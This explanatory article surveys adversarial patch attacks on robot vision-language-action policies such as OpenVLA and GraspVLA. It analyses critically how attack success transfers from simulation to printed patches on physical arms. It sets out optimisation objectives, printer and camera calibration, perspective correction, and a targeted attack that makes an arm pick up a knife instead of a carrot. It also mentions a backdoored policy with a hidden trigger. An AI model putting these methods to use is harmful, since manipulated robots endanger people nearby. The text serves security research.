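# From simulation to printed patches: how well adversarial attacks on robot policies transfer to physical arms and unseen models

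## Robot policies, adversarial patches and the steps from screen to paper

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is one kind of policy, the robotics term for a model that chooses a robot's next action from its current observations. An adversarial patch is a small image region whose colours an attacker has optimised to make a model err when the patch is in view. Such patches were first used against image classifiers and later against robots. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes patches that, at their strongest, made every simulated attempt fail. On a real arm, the patches succeeded in a little over 43% of trials.

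Most published attack success rates come from simulators, where software writes the patch straight into the image or draws it into a virtual scene. In a physical test, the patch is printed on paper. Room light falls on it, the camera lens blurs it, the arm moves in front of it, and software shrinks the image before the policy receives it. How well the attack still works has to be measured, because it depends on details that a simulated test can leave out.

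### How a VLA moves an arm

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, is a useful example because several later attacks target it or start from it. Its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and *OpenVLA* (2024) describes three parts that run in sequence. A vision encoder divides the 224-by-224-pixel image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model, Llama 2, takes the converted image and the instruction and predicts a series of items that stand for movements, much as it would predict the next words in a text.

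Each command consists of seven numbers, which Wang and colleagues write as

A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The P terms shift the robot's hand along three axes, the R terms rotate it, and the last number opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and predicts one bin per number. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, put the whole calculation on one line:

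y = f_act( f_llm( [ f_prj( f_v(x) ), tok(c) ] ) )

Here x is the image and tok(c) is the instruction cut into word pieces. The functions are the vision encoder f_v, the projector f_prj, the language model f_llm and a last step f_act that turns the output into the command y. An attacker who can only place things in the scene can change only x. A patch 50 pixels wide fills about 5% of the image and touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 squares. Even in a corner, it can alter the whole command, because the language model combines information from all the squares when it computes each of the seven numbers.

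The arm makes the small movement, the camera takes a new image, and the model computes the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop because each movement changes the next image. OpenVLA produces about six commands per second on one high-end desktop graphics card, so a ten-second task takes about sixty.

A single bad command rarely ruins a task. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a slip from one bin to the next has almost no physical effect. The images that follow also give the policy a chance to correct the error. But a patch that stays on the table appears in those images too, and it can spoil the correction.

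### Other policies

The other policies that attackers have tested differ mainly in how they produce commands. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) retrained OpenVLA to output continuous numbers instead of bins. The resulting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs eight commands at a time, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the policy processes another image. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

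π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a chunk of movements, a technique known as flow matching. The chunks in *π0* (2024) are 50 commands long, and a separate set of weights, the action expert, produces them. Its successor is π0.5, which users configure in different ways. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) it predicts ten commands and the robot runs five before the policy plans again; in *RoboQuest* (2026) it receives three camera views and predicts one second of motion. GR00T N1, from the chipmaker Nvidia, joins a vision-language module to a separate action module, and according to *GR00T N1* (2025) a single set of weights can drive one-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots.

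A world action model also predicts how the scene will change and uses that prediction to choose actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) defines the term strictly, as a model that generates future video and the matching actions together. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes policies that predict the future only as an extra training task.

These differences affect whether a patch made for one policy will work on another. A patch tuned to push OpenVLA's output from one bin to a distant one can't do the same to π0, which has no bins. Chunking also matters, because a policy that runs eight commands per image uses fewer images that the patch can corrupt, but each corrupted image affects eight movements instead of one.

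### What a patch attack computes

To optimise a patch, the attacker needs a way of inserting it into images. Lu and colleagues give the pasting formula:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ R(δ; T)

The patch is δ, and T is a transformation such as a shift, a skew or a rotation. R(δ; T) is the transformed patch, drawn on an otherwise empty image of the same size as x. The mask M is 1 at every pixel the transformed patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.30 stays at 0.30 if the patch doesn't cover it, but becomes 0.85 if the patch covers it with a colour of brightness 0.85.

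The attacker then searches for the patch that does the most damage on average:

δ* = arg max E over x, T of [ J(x′; π) ], with the area of δ below a set limit

π is the policy, and J is a score for the damage, for instance the distance between the commands with and without the patch. In an untargeted attack any error that makes the task fail will do. A targeted attack rewards one result that the attacker has chosen, such as no movement along a particular axis. With access to the policy's weights, the attacker can compute the gradient, that is, how J responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the patch, and can then nudge all the pixels in the useful direction many times over.

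The symbol E stands for an average over many images and many random transformations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this averaging under the name expectation over transformation. An invented example shows what it does. Let J run from 0 (no effect) to 1, and compare two patches under three conditions:

| | Straight on | Tilted | Dim light | Average |
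|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Patch B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

An attacker who optimises only for the straight-on view gets patch A, which loses nearly all its effect once the camera tilts. Averaging the scores across all three views favours patch B. The search makes the same trade-off for each pixel. If brightening one pixel raises the straight-on score by 0.06 but lowers each of the other two by 0.05, the average falls by about 0.013 and the search rejects the change.

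Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. Their method does not guarantee that the attack will work under conditions outside the range the attacker chose.

Printed attacks are older than VLAs. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. An image classifier that had labelled the scene a banana with 97% confidence then labelled it a toaster with 99%. The sticker did not depend on the scene, whereas most earlier attacks altered one particular image or object. On a phone app whose model had not been used in the optimisation, the sticker worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surface patterns and took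 100 photographs of each. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. The mean success rate over 200 simulated objects was 83.4%. This comparison cannot show how much printing weakened the attack, because only two objects were printed and success rates varied widely among the simulated ones.

Attacks on robots use most of these methods. Wang and colleagues apply random shear and rotation during optimisation, and Lu and colleagues apply random position, skew and rotation. The patch also has to be independent of the scene in a wider sense, working at every moment of a task while the arm moves, and preferably in other tasks as well. While a classifier gets a photograph right or wrong, robot researchers measure a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the user's task, and the failure rate is the share in which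 it does not.

The practice of comparing a patch with a harmless object also carried over to robot studies. Brown and colleagues compared their sticker with a picture of a toaster. Robot studies can use a control patch, which is a grey or random-noise patch of the same size in the same position, since any strange object on a table may confuse a policy. Omitting this control can make an attack seem considerably more effective than it is. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found that one model failed to locate 56.2% of vehicles in aerial images with an optimised patch, but also 32.6% with an unoptimised design of the same size.

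### From pasted pixels to a failed task

Pasting is the easiest case for the attacker because the colours reach the policy exactly as computed and nothing can cover them. The formula does not include depth, so if the gripper moves across the patch's position, the patch hides it. This can inflate the measured effect, since a policy may fail because it cannot see the gripper, whatever colours the patch has. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing positions that did not cover objects or the robot.

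A rendered patch is an object in the simulated scene. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places its patch on the supporting surface, where perspective distorts it and nearer objects hide parts of it. A camera looking down at 30 degrees to the table top shows a flat square at about half its depth (sin 30° = 0.5), so viewing angle alone reduces a pattern of 50 rows to roughly 25. A second camera on the robot's wrist has a different view of the patch, which changes constantly as the arm moves. The simulator still determines the colours and lighting.

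Printing a patch changes its colours. A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, and it replaces any colour outside that range with one from the edge of it. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid than requested. Prints also tend to come out dark. In *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), the average difference was 30 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, and a patch that worked on screen failed when printed. The printed patch worked once the researchers simulated the darkening and a slight blur during optimisation.

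Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, tested the same patches pasted digitally and printed, using two object detectors and five everyday objects. Average detector confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the pasted patch and 0.90 with the printed one. Less than a quarter of the effect survived printing, even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. Between the digital and printed patches, 99.34% of pixels differed, but about 78% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest brightness differences are more informative, at 221 steps between screen and print against 75 between the successive photographs. The patches came from a standard toolkit at its default settings, so an attacker who models the printer may well lose less of the effect.

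Limiting a patch's colours does not necessarily weaken the attack. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the optimisation to colours their printer could produce, the simulated patch became consistently stronger on three of six segmentation models (models that outline objects in an image) and weaker on some others. Much of the harm to printed attacks probably comes from optimising in one set of colours and printing in another, and some attackers now calibrate the colours beforehand, as in *TRAP* (2026). Still, the printed decals of Shrestha and colleagues produced no successes, though their physical test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate they had measured in simulation.

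Photographing the patch changes it further. Glossy paper reflects lamps as white spots that hide the colours beneath them. Automatic exposure brightens or darkens the whole frame, including the patch, and poor focus or motion blurs fine patterns. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that the appearance of a printed patch depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. It also tested a simple imitation of the print, pasted into digital images, which performed about as well as the original patch in the same position. This did not match the results in the real room, so imitating the print's appearance was evidently not enough to reproduce them.

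Resizing then permanently removes fine detail. If software shrinks a crop of 720 by 720 pixels to 224 by 224, each remaining pixel averages about ten camera pixels, and a patch 100 pixels wide becomes 31 pixels wide. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur their patch during optimisation to the level of detail that the camera can resolve.

A patch that survives printing and is captured clearly by the camera must still change what the arm does. Suppose it shifts every command by 5 millimetres. If the shifts alternate between left and right, they largely cancel, and the smoothing built into many arm controllers removes much of the rest. If they all go left and the policy never corrects them, twenty commands move the hand 10 centimetres off course, enough to miss a bowl. The size of the error on a single image is therefore a poor predictor of whether the task will fail, and only complete attempts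 on a moving arm can show whether it does.

### Where researchers test

Much of the simulated evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm. Attack studies mostly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. According to *LIBERO* (2023), the robot must put a bowl on a plate in every Spatial task, and only the spatial relationships change. In the Object suite, the object to pick up changes. In the Goal suite, the instruction changes while the objects and layout stay fixed. The Long suite has longer tasks with varied objects and layouts.

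Wang and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite, and Liu and colleagues ran 100. With 100 attempts and a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points. The OpenVLA policies in these tests are often separate copies of one model, each retrained on a single suite. When a patch transfers from the Long copy to the Spatial copy, the two models are therefore much more closely related than OpenVLA and π0 are.

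SimplerEnv simulates common real robot set-ups. *Chain of World* (2026), which uses it with a WidowX arm, notes a strong correlation between SimplerEnv results and real-robot performance. That correlation is for ordinary task success and may not hold under attack, because a simulator can get fine image details wrong without affecting normal performance, and a patch can exploit those details.

BridgeData V2 is a dataset of 60,096 recordings of real robots in 24 environments, covering 13 skills such as grasping and placing. The arm in a recording cannot react to a patch, so researchers who optimise a patch on these images have to test it elsewhere. This can lead to confusing labels. For example, Wang and colleagues label one set of results "physical" because the patches came from BridgeData V2 images, although they tested them in the LIBERO simulator.

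### What the attacker has

An attacker needs a model to compute gradients, and attacks differ in which model the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim policy itself, including its weights. This is realistic when someone runs a public model such as OpenVLA without changes, but much less so when a company has retrained the model privately.

Black-box attacks don't use the victim's weights or gradients. One approach is to optimise the patch on a different policy, the surrogate, and rely on the victim reacting similarly. Lu and colleagues use this setting because they think white-box results reveal little about transfer between policies. Liu and colleagues also use it, with a world action model, FastWAM, as the surrogate and four other policies as victims. Their attacker has no access to the victims' weights or gradients, but still has the simulator's camera parameters,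 its depth measurements and the reference positions of the objects, which an outsider in a real workplace would have to measure or guess.

An attacker may also have no access to a robot policy and work from a public base model instead. OpenVLA is built on Prismatic, a vision-language model whose image encoders (SigLIP and DINOv2) and language model all have openly available weights. An attacker can optimise a patch against these models, hoping that the finished policy has kept their weaknesses. However, training for robot control changes the models. The OpenVLA paper reports that the vision encoder had to be retrained for good performance, so the robot's encoder differs somewhat from the public one.

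An attacker who can only query the policy shows it candidate patches, observes the commands or the outcome, and improves the patch by trial and error. This takes computing time in a simulator, but on a physical arm each query that depends on the outcome requires a complete attempt at a task, which people nearby may notice.

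## The first printed test: 100% failure in simulation, 43% on a UR10e arm

Wang and colleagues posted their attack on OpenVLA in November 2024 and presented it at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in October 2025. It appears to be the first attack on a VLA tested with a physical patch in front of a working arm. Researchers had already carried out physical attacks on other robot software. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites two such papers from 2024, one on networks that judge possible grasps and one on motion planners.

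Newer models have since overtaken OpenVLA. *Beyond Which* (2026) has a table of LIBERO results that includes OpenVLA-OFT, its direct successor, and X-VLA, a more recent VLA that completes 98.1% of attempts. The attack results are for the original OpenVLA, which fails almost a quarter of the time even without an attack, so every failure rate below should be read against that baseline.

### Three ways to spoil a movement

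Roboticists call the seven numbers in an OpenVLA command degrees of freedom. A standard attack on a classifier is designed only to make the answer wrong, so it can succeed by shifting a number harmlessly to the neighbouring bin. Wang and colleagues wrote three objectives that account for the robot's movement.

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes one or more of the numbers as far as possible from their correct values. Wang and colleagues measure the result as the normalised action discrepancy, or NAD:

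NAD = average over i of |F(x)ᵢ − yᵢ| / dᵢ

F(x)ᵢ is the policy's output for number i, yᵢ is the correct value, and dᵢ is the distance from yᵢ to the farther end of the permitted range. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2. The farther end is −1, which is 1.2 away. If the patch changes the output to −0.4, the error is 0.6 and the NAD is 50%.

The optimisation can't use this score directly, because OpenVLA outputs the most probable bin and a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change which bin that is. UADA therefore uses the average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities. If the policy gives bins 100 and 200 a probability of one half each, the average is 150, and it rises smoothly as probability shifts towards bin 200.

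The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers that move the hand through space. It treats them as an arrow and minimises

α · cos θ + β / ‖p′ − p‖

where p is the correct arrow, p′ is the arrow under attack, θ is the angle between them, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The second term shrinks as the arrows move apart. The search thus favours patches that send the hand the wrong way by a large amount.

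The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) forces chosen numbers in the policy's output to a fixed value, usually zero. If the first number is zero, the hand stops moving along the x-axis. The direct measure of success is the distance between the policy's output and the attacker's target value. A successful attack can make the robot fail its task, but it doesn't always do so.

### Results in the simulator

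For their main simulated test, Wang and colleagues optimised patches on the copy of OpenVLA retrained for LIBERO's Long suite. They pasted each patch at a fixed position in the image and tested it on that copy and on the copies for the other three suites. Only the Long results are white-box; the others measure transfer between close relatives. The average failure rate was 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with random noise in place of an optimised one. By suite, the failure rates were as follows:

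| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Standard untargeted attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 100% | 83.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% |

Noise added less than five points, so the optimised colours must account for nearly all of the rest. The standard attack also reached 100% everywhere, so UADA could not do better on this measure. The evidence in favour of UADA is its larger action error, an NAD of 18.1% against 14.1% when both attacks aimed at the x-axis. It is striking that errors less than a fifth of the largest possible size were enough to cause these failures, but they recur with every image.

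The four failure rates without a patch match the OpenVLA success rates listed in *Beyond Which* to the last decimal. Wang and colleagues probably took them from OpenVLA's published results rather than rerunning the unpatched policy. This hardly matters for a rise from 23.5% to 100%, but it matters more where a patch adds only ten percentage points.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks in *AttackVLA* and got nearly the same results on OpenVLA, with average failure rates of 100% for UADA, 94.2% for UPA and 100% for TMA. Under the same three attacks, SpatialVLA, a policy that adds three-dimensional position information to the image, failed in only 39.5%, 43.6% and 54.7% of attempts. According to the table in *Beyond Which*, SpatialVLA fails about 22% of LIBERO attempts without any patch, so the attacks may have added as little as 18 percentage points.

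Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to the simple bins into which it divides movements. That is plausible, but SpatialVLA also uses bins, though more elaborate ones, and the two models differ in other ways. The rerun does show that OpenVLA's near-total failure is reproducible and that it doesn't reliably predict how other policies will perform under attack.

### Movements the task does not need

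TMA shows more closely how a wrong command leads to a failed task, because it targets one number at a time. The next table gives the failure rates, averaged over the four suites, when Wang and colleagues forced each number to zero with patches from the simulated set-up.

| Number forced to zero | Distance from zero | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along x | 0.022 | 97.8% |
| Movement along y | 0.029 | 97.5% |
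| Movement along z | 0.040 | 96.8% |
| Rotation about x | 0.029 | 73.4% |
| Rotation about y | 0.024 | 96.8% |
| Rotation about z | 0.023 | 88.3% |
| Gripper | 0.046 | 84.1% |

The patches for movement along y and rotation about x brought the output equally close to zero, yet their failure rates differ by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues examined attempts that succeeded despite the attack and found that the patch had often targeted a redundant degree of freedom, meaning one that the task does not use. In their example, the robot can pick a black bowl off a ramekin without changing its hand's orientation. The correct value for rotation about x therefore stays near zero, and a patch that forces it to zero changes the robot's motion very little.

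The output for a redundant number would be close to zero even without a patch, so a small distance for that number in the table does not prove that the attacker controls anything.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, however. If the patch only zeroed an unneeded rotation, the failure rate should have stayed near 23.5%, but it rose to 73.4%. Some tasks do need the rotation. The TMA objective also scores only the chosen number and doesn't restrict the other six, so a patch can disturb them as a side effect. Such side effects probably caused many of the failures, although Wang and colleagues don't report how far the other numbers moved.

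They also tried forcing movement along x to values other than zero. The average failure rate was 82.5% for a target of 0.5, 87.8% for −0.5, 78.4% for 1.0 and 74.2% for −1.0, all below the 97.8% for zero. The patches also hit the extreme targets less accurately, missing by 0.107 to 0.132 on average. In these tests, holding the hand still along an axis was easier than driving it at full command. Both outcomes count as a failed task, although they are very different for a person standing beside the robot.

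### The "physical" setting

For the results they label "physical", Wang and colleagues optimised the patches on the original OpenVLA model with BridgeData V2 images, then pasted them into LIBERO and tested them on the same four simulated copies as before. On their project page, the videos under "Physical Setup" all show LIBERO suites, and the real arm appears under a separate heading. The "physical" results are easy to mistake for real-arm results, but their highest average failure rate, 89.1% for a TMA patch, is about twice the rate on the real arm.

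The results are still useful as a test of transfer. The surrogate was the general OpenVLA model, the victims were copies retrained on simulated tasks, and the patches had never met a LIBERO image during optimisation. Failure rates for the untargeted attacks were much lower than before:

| Patch | NAD | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
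| Standard, x only | 26.7% | 85.4% | 56.4% | 77.3% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Standard, x, y and z | 23.8% | 78.1% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| UADA, x only | 31.9% | 73.4% | 33.5% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| UADA, x, y and z | 26.4% | 85.9% | 49.5% | 32.1% | 60.5% | 57.0% |
| UPA | 26.9% | 86.4% | 42.7% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 60.9% |

The Spatial copy was vulnerable to every patch, while the Goal copy lost only 11 points to one of the UADA patches. More surprisingly, UADA on the x-axis produced the largest action error (NAD) but the lowest average failure rate, while the standard attack on the same axis produced a smaller error and the highest failure rate. The paper gives one NAD per patch, not one per victim, so the figure presumably describes the surrogate. If so, increasing the surrogate's errors did not make the patch more effective on the victims, and the robot-specific objective was worse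 than the standard one at making the victims fail, which is what an outside attacker would care about.

Some of the optimised patches also look like robot joints, which led Wang and colleagues to suspect that the policies depend on the appearance of the arm in their training data.

### A policy from outside the family

All these victims descend from one model. The paper's supplement adds a harder test on LLaRA, a separately developed vision-language policy. Wang and colleagues pasted eight patches, four from each set-up, into the top-left corner of the image and measured failures at four difficulty levels in VIMA, a simulated environment.

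| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 10.0% | 11.9% | 20.8% | 66.2% |
| Least effective patch | 12.7% | 16.5% | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Most effective patch | 16.3% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 76.4% |

The supplement's text names the wrong patch for three of the four highest rates. According to its table, the UADA patch made from BridgeData images was the most effective at L1 and L2. The standard attack on the x-axis was the most effective at L3, with a patch from LIBERO, and at L4, with a patch from BridgeData V2.

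The paper calls the increases significant. Every patch raised the failure rate at every level, which would be unlikely if the patches had no effect. But the increases range from 1.3 to 15.3 percentage points. Choosing the best of eight patches at each level also makes the attack look stronger than any single patch was, and an attacker has to choose one in advance. The best single patch, UADA from BridgeData images, raised the average failure rate from 27.2% to 37.0%.

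The patches from LIBERO fared worse. The three standard and UADA patches among them had made the OpenVLA copies fail every attempt, but on LLaRA they added only five to six points on average. Random noise had added nearly five points to OpenVLA's failures in LIBERO. Wang and colleagues report no noise patch for LLaRA, so it is unclear how much of this small effect came from the optimised colours and how much from having an odd square in the corner of the image. The patches from real-robot images, which were weaker on the OpenVLA copies, were all slightly stronger on LLaRA. In these tests, a patch's success on models closely related to its surrogate did not help predict its success on an unrelated model.

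### On the UR10e

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a Universal Robots UR10e, an industrial arm, with a two-finger gripper and a single webcam fixed in a shoulder-height view. They placed a UADA patch in the scene without adapting it further, and had not optimised it for changes in lighting or a printer's colour errors. Over 100 trials, the attack success rate was just over 43%. Successful attacks made the arm move erratically, as in the simulator. Wang and colleagues regard these movements as a danger to people nearby, but do not report their speed or force.

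The main text describes three tasks, grasping, placement and manipulation, but the supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl and turning a pot upright. The three may be categories, since the paper's introduction also mentions four tasks. Neither the main text nor the supplement gives results for each task, so the patch may have disrupted all of them about equally, or disrupted one severely and barely affected the rest.

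A more serious uncertainty is how often the robot would have failed without the patch. According to the supplement, Wang and colleagues used only tasks that the policy had performed successfully before they introduced the patch. This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming the patch for tasks the robot could never do, but a policy that has completed a task once may well fail the next time. If the robot normally completed 90% of attempts at the chosen tasks, about ten of the 100 trials would have failed anyway, and the patch would be responsible for roughly 33 failures instead of 43. The paper reports no repeated trials without the patch, so the true figure can't be calculated.

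The paper doesn't report a control patch on the real arm either. Random noise made little difference in the LIBERO simulator, but that may not hold on a real table. The paper also omits the patch's printed size, the printing method and the lighting. It doesn't say whether OpenVLA was retrained for the UR10e, so it is hard to tell whether the attacker had the victim policy's exact weights or only those of a closely related model.

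The 100% and 43% failure rates belong to different patches, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the attack was lost in moving from simulation to a physical arm. Wang and colleagues compare the real result with 85.9%, the simulated failure rate on the Spatial suite for the UADA patch made from BridgeData images, so this is presumably the patch they printed. This comparison still favours the simulated result, for two reasons. Spatial was the suite on which that patch worked best, and the simulated rate includes attempts that would have failed without the patch, while they designed the real test to exclude such failures.

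A fairer figure is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the patch spoiled. If f₀ is the failure rate without the patch and f₁ the rate with it, and if every attempt that fails without the patch would also fail with it, the share is

(f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

For the Spatial suite this gives (0.859 − 0.153) / 0.847, or 83%. Across all four suites, the average failure rate was 57.0% with the patch and 23.5% without one, so the share falls to 44%, almost the same as the 43% on the real arm. The agreement is surely partly a coincidence, because the tasks, camera and arm were all different and chance could have affected the result of only 100 trials. Still, the experiment gives no firm evidence that printing halved the effect. Much of the apparent loss had already occurred in the simulator, when the patch was used on retrained copies of the model it was made for.

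Li and colleagues later ran a similar physical test with a different arm and policy. They printed a TMA patch from their simulated experiments and placed it in front of a Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes movements as tokens for a language model. The arm failed in 42.5% of 200 trials. This seems to confirm the UR10e result, and it is higher than the 24.8% failure rate that the same kind of attack achieved against π0-fast in LIBERO.

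The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues count every failed attempt as a success for the attack, including those that would have failed anyway. On the same arm, they also tested a version of π0-fast that they had trained to respond to a hidden trigger. It completed 60% of its attempts when the trigger was absent. If the ordinary policy was no more reliable than that, about 40% of its attempts would have failed without the printed patch, and the patch would have added less than three percentage points.

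## Printed patches built for one known policy: TRAP and TRACO

Wang and colleagues placed their patch in front of the UR10e without adjusting it for a printer's colours or the room's lighting. In 2026, three research groups tested printed patches on physical arms, assuming the attacker had access to the victim policy's internals. Two of the groups also modelled the printer and the camera. These conditions are close to ideal for an attacker.

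TRAP and TRACO are targeted in a stricter sense than TMA, which holds one number of the command at a fixed value. They succeed only if the robot completes a different task, chosen by the attacker, while the user's instruction stays the same. Robots rarely do this by accident, so these attack success rates need less correction for ordinary failures. But the rates also exclude attempts in which the patch makes the robot fail the user's task without completing the attacker's.

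### Changing the plan as well as the movement

Researchers from Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology presented *TRAP* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The attack targets VLAs that use chain-of-thought reasoning, meaning they generate a plan before they output a movement. The form of the plan differs across the three policies they tested. InstructVLA generates the next subtask in words, MolmoAct generates a path for the gripper, and GraspVLA predicts a box around the object to pick up, then a grasp position.

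The researchers first measured how strongly the plan controls the arm. They let GraspVLA generate a plan for one object, then replaced the instruction with one that named a different object. The robot completed the task in the plan in 94.2% of attempts, as often as without the swap, and never completed the task in the new instruction. In MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the plan and the instruction had about equal influence.

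The patch therefore has to change the plan, and the attack minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_plan + λ₁ L_action + λ₂ L_content + λ₃ L_smooth

The attacker obtains the target plan and movements by running the unattacked policy with the attacker's instruction and recording its output. L_plan is the sum of −log P over the items in that plan, where P is the probability that the policy assigns to each item when it receives the patched image and the user's instruction. An item with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. L_action compares the policy's movements with the target movements. It uses the same calculation as L_plan for MolmoAct, which divides movements into bins, and the squared distance between the policy's path and the target path for GraspVLA and InstructVLA, which output continuous numbers. L_content keeps the patch looking like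 an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a car. L_smooth penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which makes the patch less conspicuous and should also help with printing, since cameras and resizing remove fine detail.

In the simulator, *TRAP* reports the following attack success rates, averaged over five pairs of tasks for each policy:

| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
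|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Movements only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% |
| Plan and movements (TRAP) | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% |

For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, nearly all the success came from attacking the plan. The attack on InstructVLA needed both terms. When the patch targeted only its plan, the policy generated the attacker's subtask but then tended to repeat a single movement. The attack evidently didn't depend on the objects being in particular places. The researchers optimised each patch on 25 object arrangements, and on ten new ones the average success rate fell only from 52.5% to 51.6%.

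### Modelling the printer and the camera

To prepare a patch for printing, the researchers print a board of known colours, photograph it under real conditions and fit a small neural network that predicts the photographed colour from the requested one. During optimisation, every candidate patch passes through this network before it is pasted into an image. For example, if a pure red with values (1.0, 0.0, 0.0) appears in the photograph as (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), the search scores the patch with the duller red, so the score doesn't benefit from vividness that the printer can't reproduce.

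This calibration is specific to a printer, a camera and the lighting on the day. An attacker would need some access to the room, or a good copy of its conditions, and *TRAP* assumes the attacker may have such measurements. The evidence that calibration helps is a set of images in which the calibrated patch looks much more like the photographed one. The images are a reasonable check on the colours, but they don't show how many more attacks succeed because of the calibration.

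The other preparation corrects for perspective. A square sheet lying on a table looks like a trapezium to a camera at the edge of the table, and a 3-by-3 matrix called a homography describes the change exactly for any flat sheet. It sends a point (u, v) on the patch to the image point

x = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)
y = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

The division makes distant parts smaller. As an invented example, let x = 100u / (1 + v) and y = 100v / (1 + v), with u and v running from 0 to 1. The near edge of the patch (v = 0) is 100 pixels wide in the image and the far edge (v = 1) is 50. The middle of the patch (v = 0.5) is at about y = 33, two thirds of the way to the far edge at y = 50, so the far half of the pattern takes up a third of the patch's height in the image. A search that includes this step can put the important parts of the pattern where the camera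 still resolves them.

If the camera and sheet are fixed, the matrix does not change. The attacker then uses expectation over transformation to add random variation around it, allowing for small errors in placement and lighting.

### A carrot, a knife and a tablecloth

The physical test in *TRAP* used GraspVLA on a Franka Panda arm with a front and a side camera. The user told the robot to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife instead. The researchers laid a printed patch 20 centimetres square on the table and ran 15 trials. The patch redirected the plan towards the attacker's goal for at least one step in 13 trials, and the robot went on to pick up the knife in five of the 15 (33%). The comparison run illustrated in the paper used a plain black square, a simple form of control patch.

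The count of 13 is a weak measure because the policy replans repeatedly during an attempt, and one wrong plan may hardly move the arm. The result of five out of 15 is more important. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Even 62% is below GraspVLA's simulated average of 75.8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the objects and cameras also differed, so printing may not account for all of it.

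The researchers identify two main causes of failure. The first is that when the arm moved a long way, the images no longer resembled those used in the optimisation, and the patch lost its effect. GraspVLA also starts each chunk of movements from random numbers, as π0 does, which makes its response to the same patch less predictable. The second cause is that the policy sometimes located the patch instead of the knife, so the attack changed the plan, but to a target the attacker didn't want. In these cases GraspVLA's predicted box lay over the printed sheet, possibly because the optimisation had given the patch some of the knife's green texture.

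A second version of the patch measures 57 by 43 centimetres, about six times the area of the first, and serves as a tablecloth under the objects. The *TRAP* project page shows the robot picking up the knife from it. The page also shows a second task, in which the user asks for a computer mouse and the robot picks up scissors. In other illustrated runs, the tablecloth still worked after the researchers moved the objects, added more or changed the lighting.

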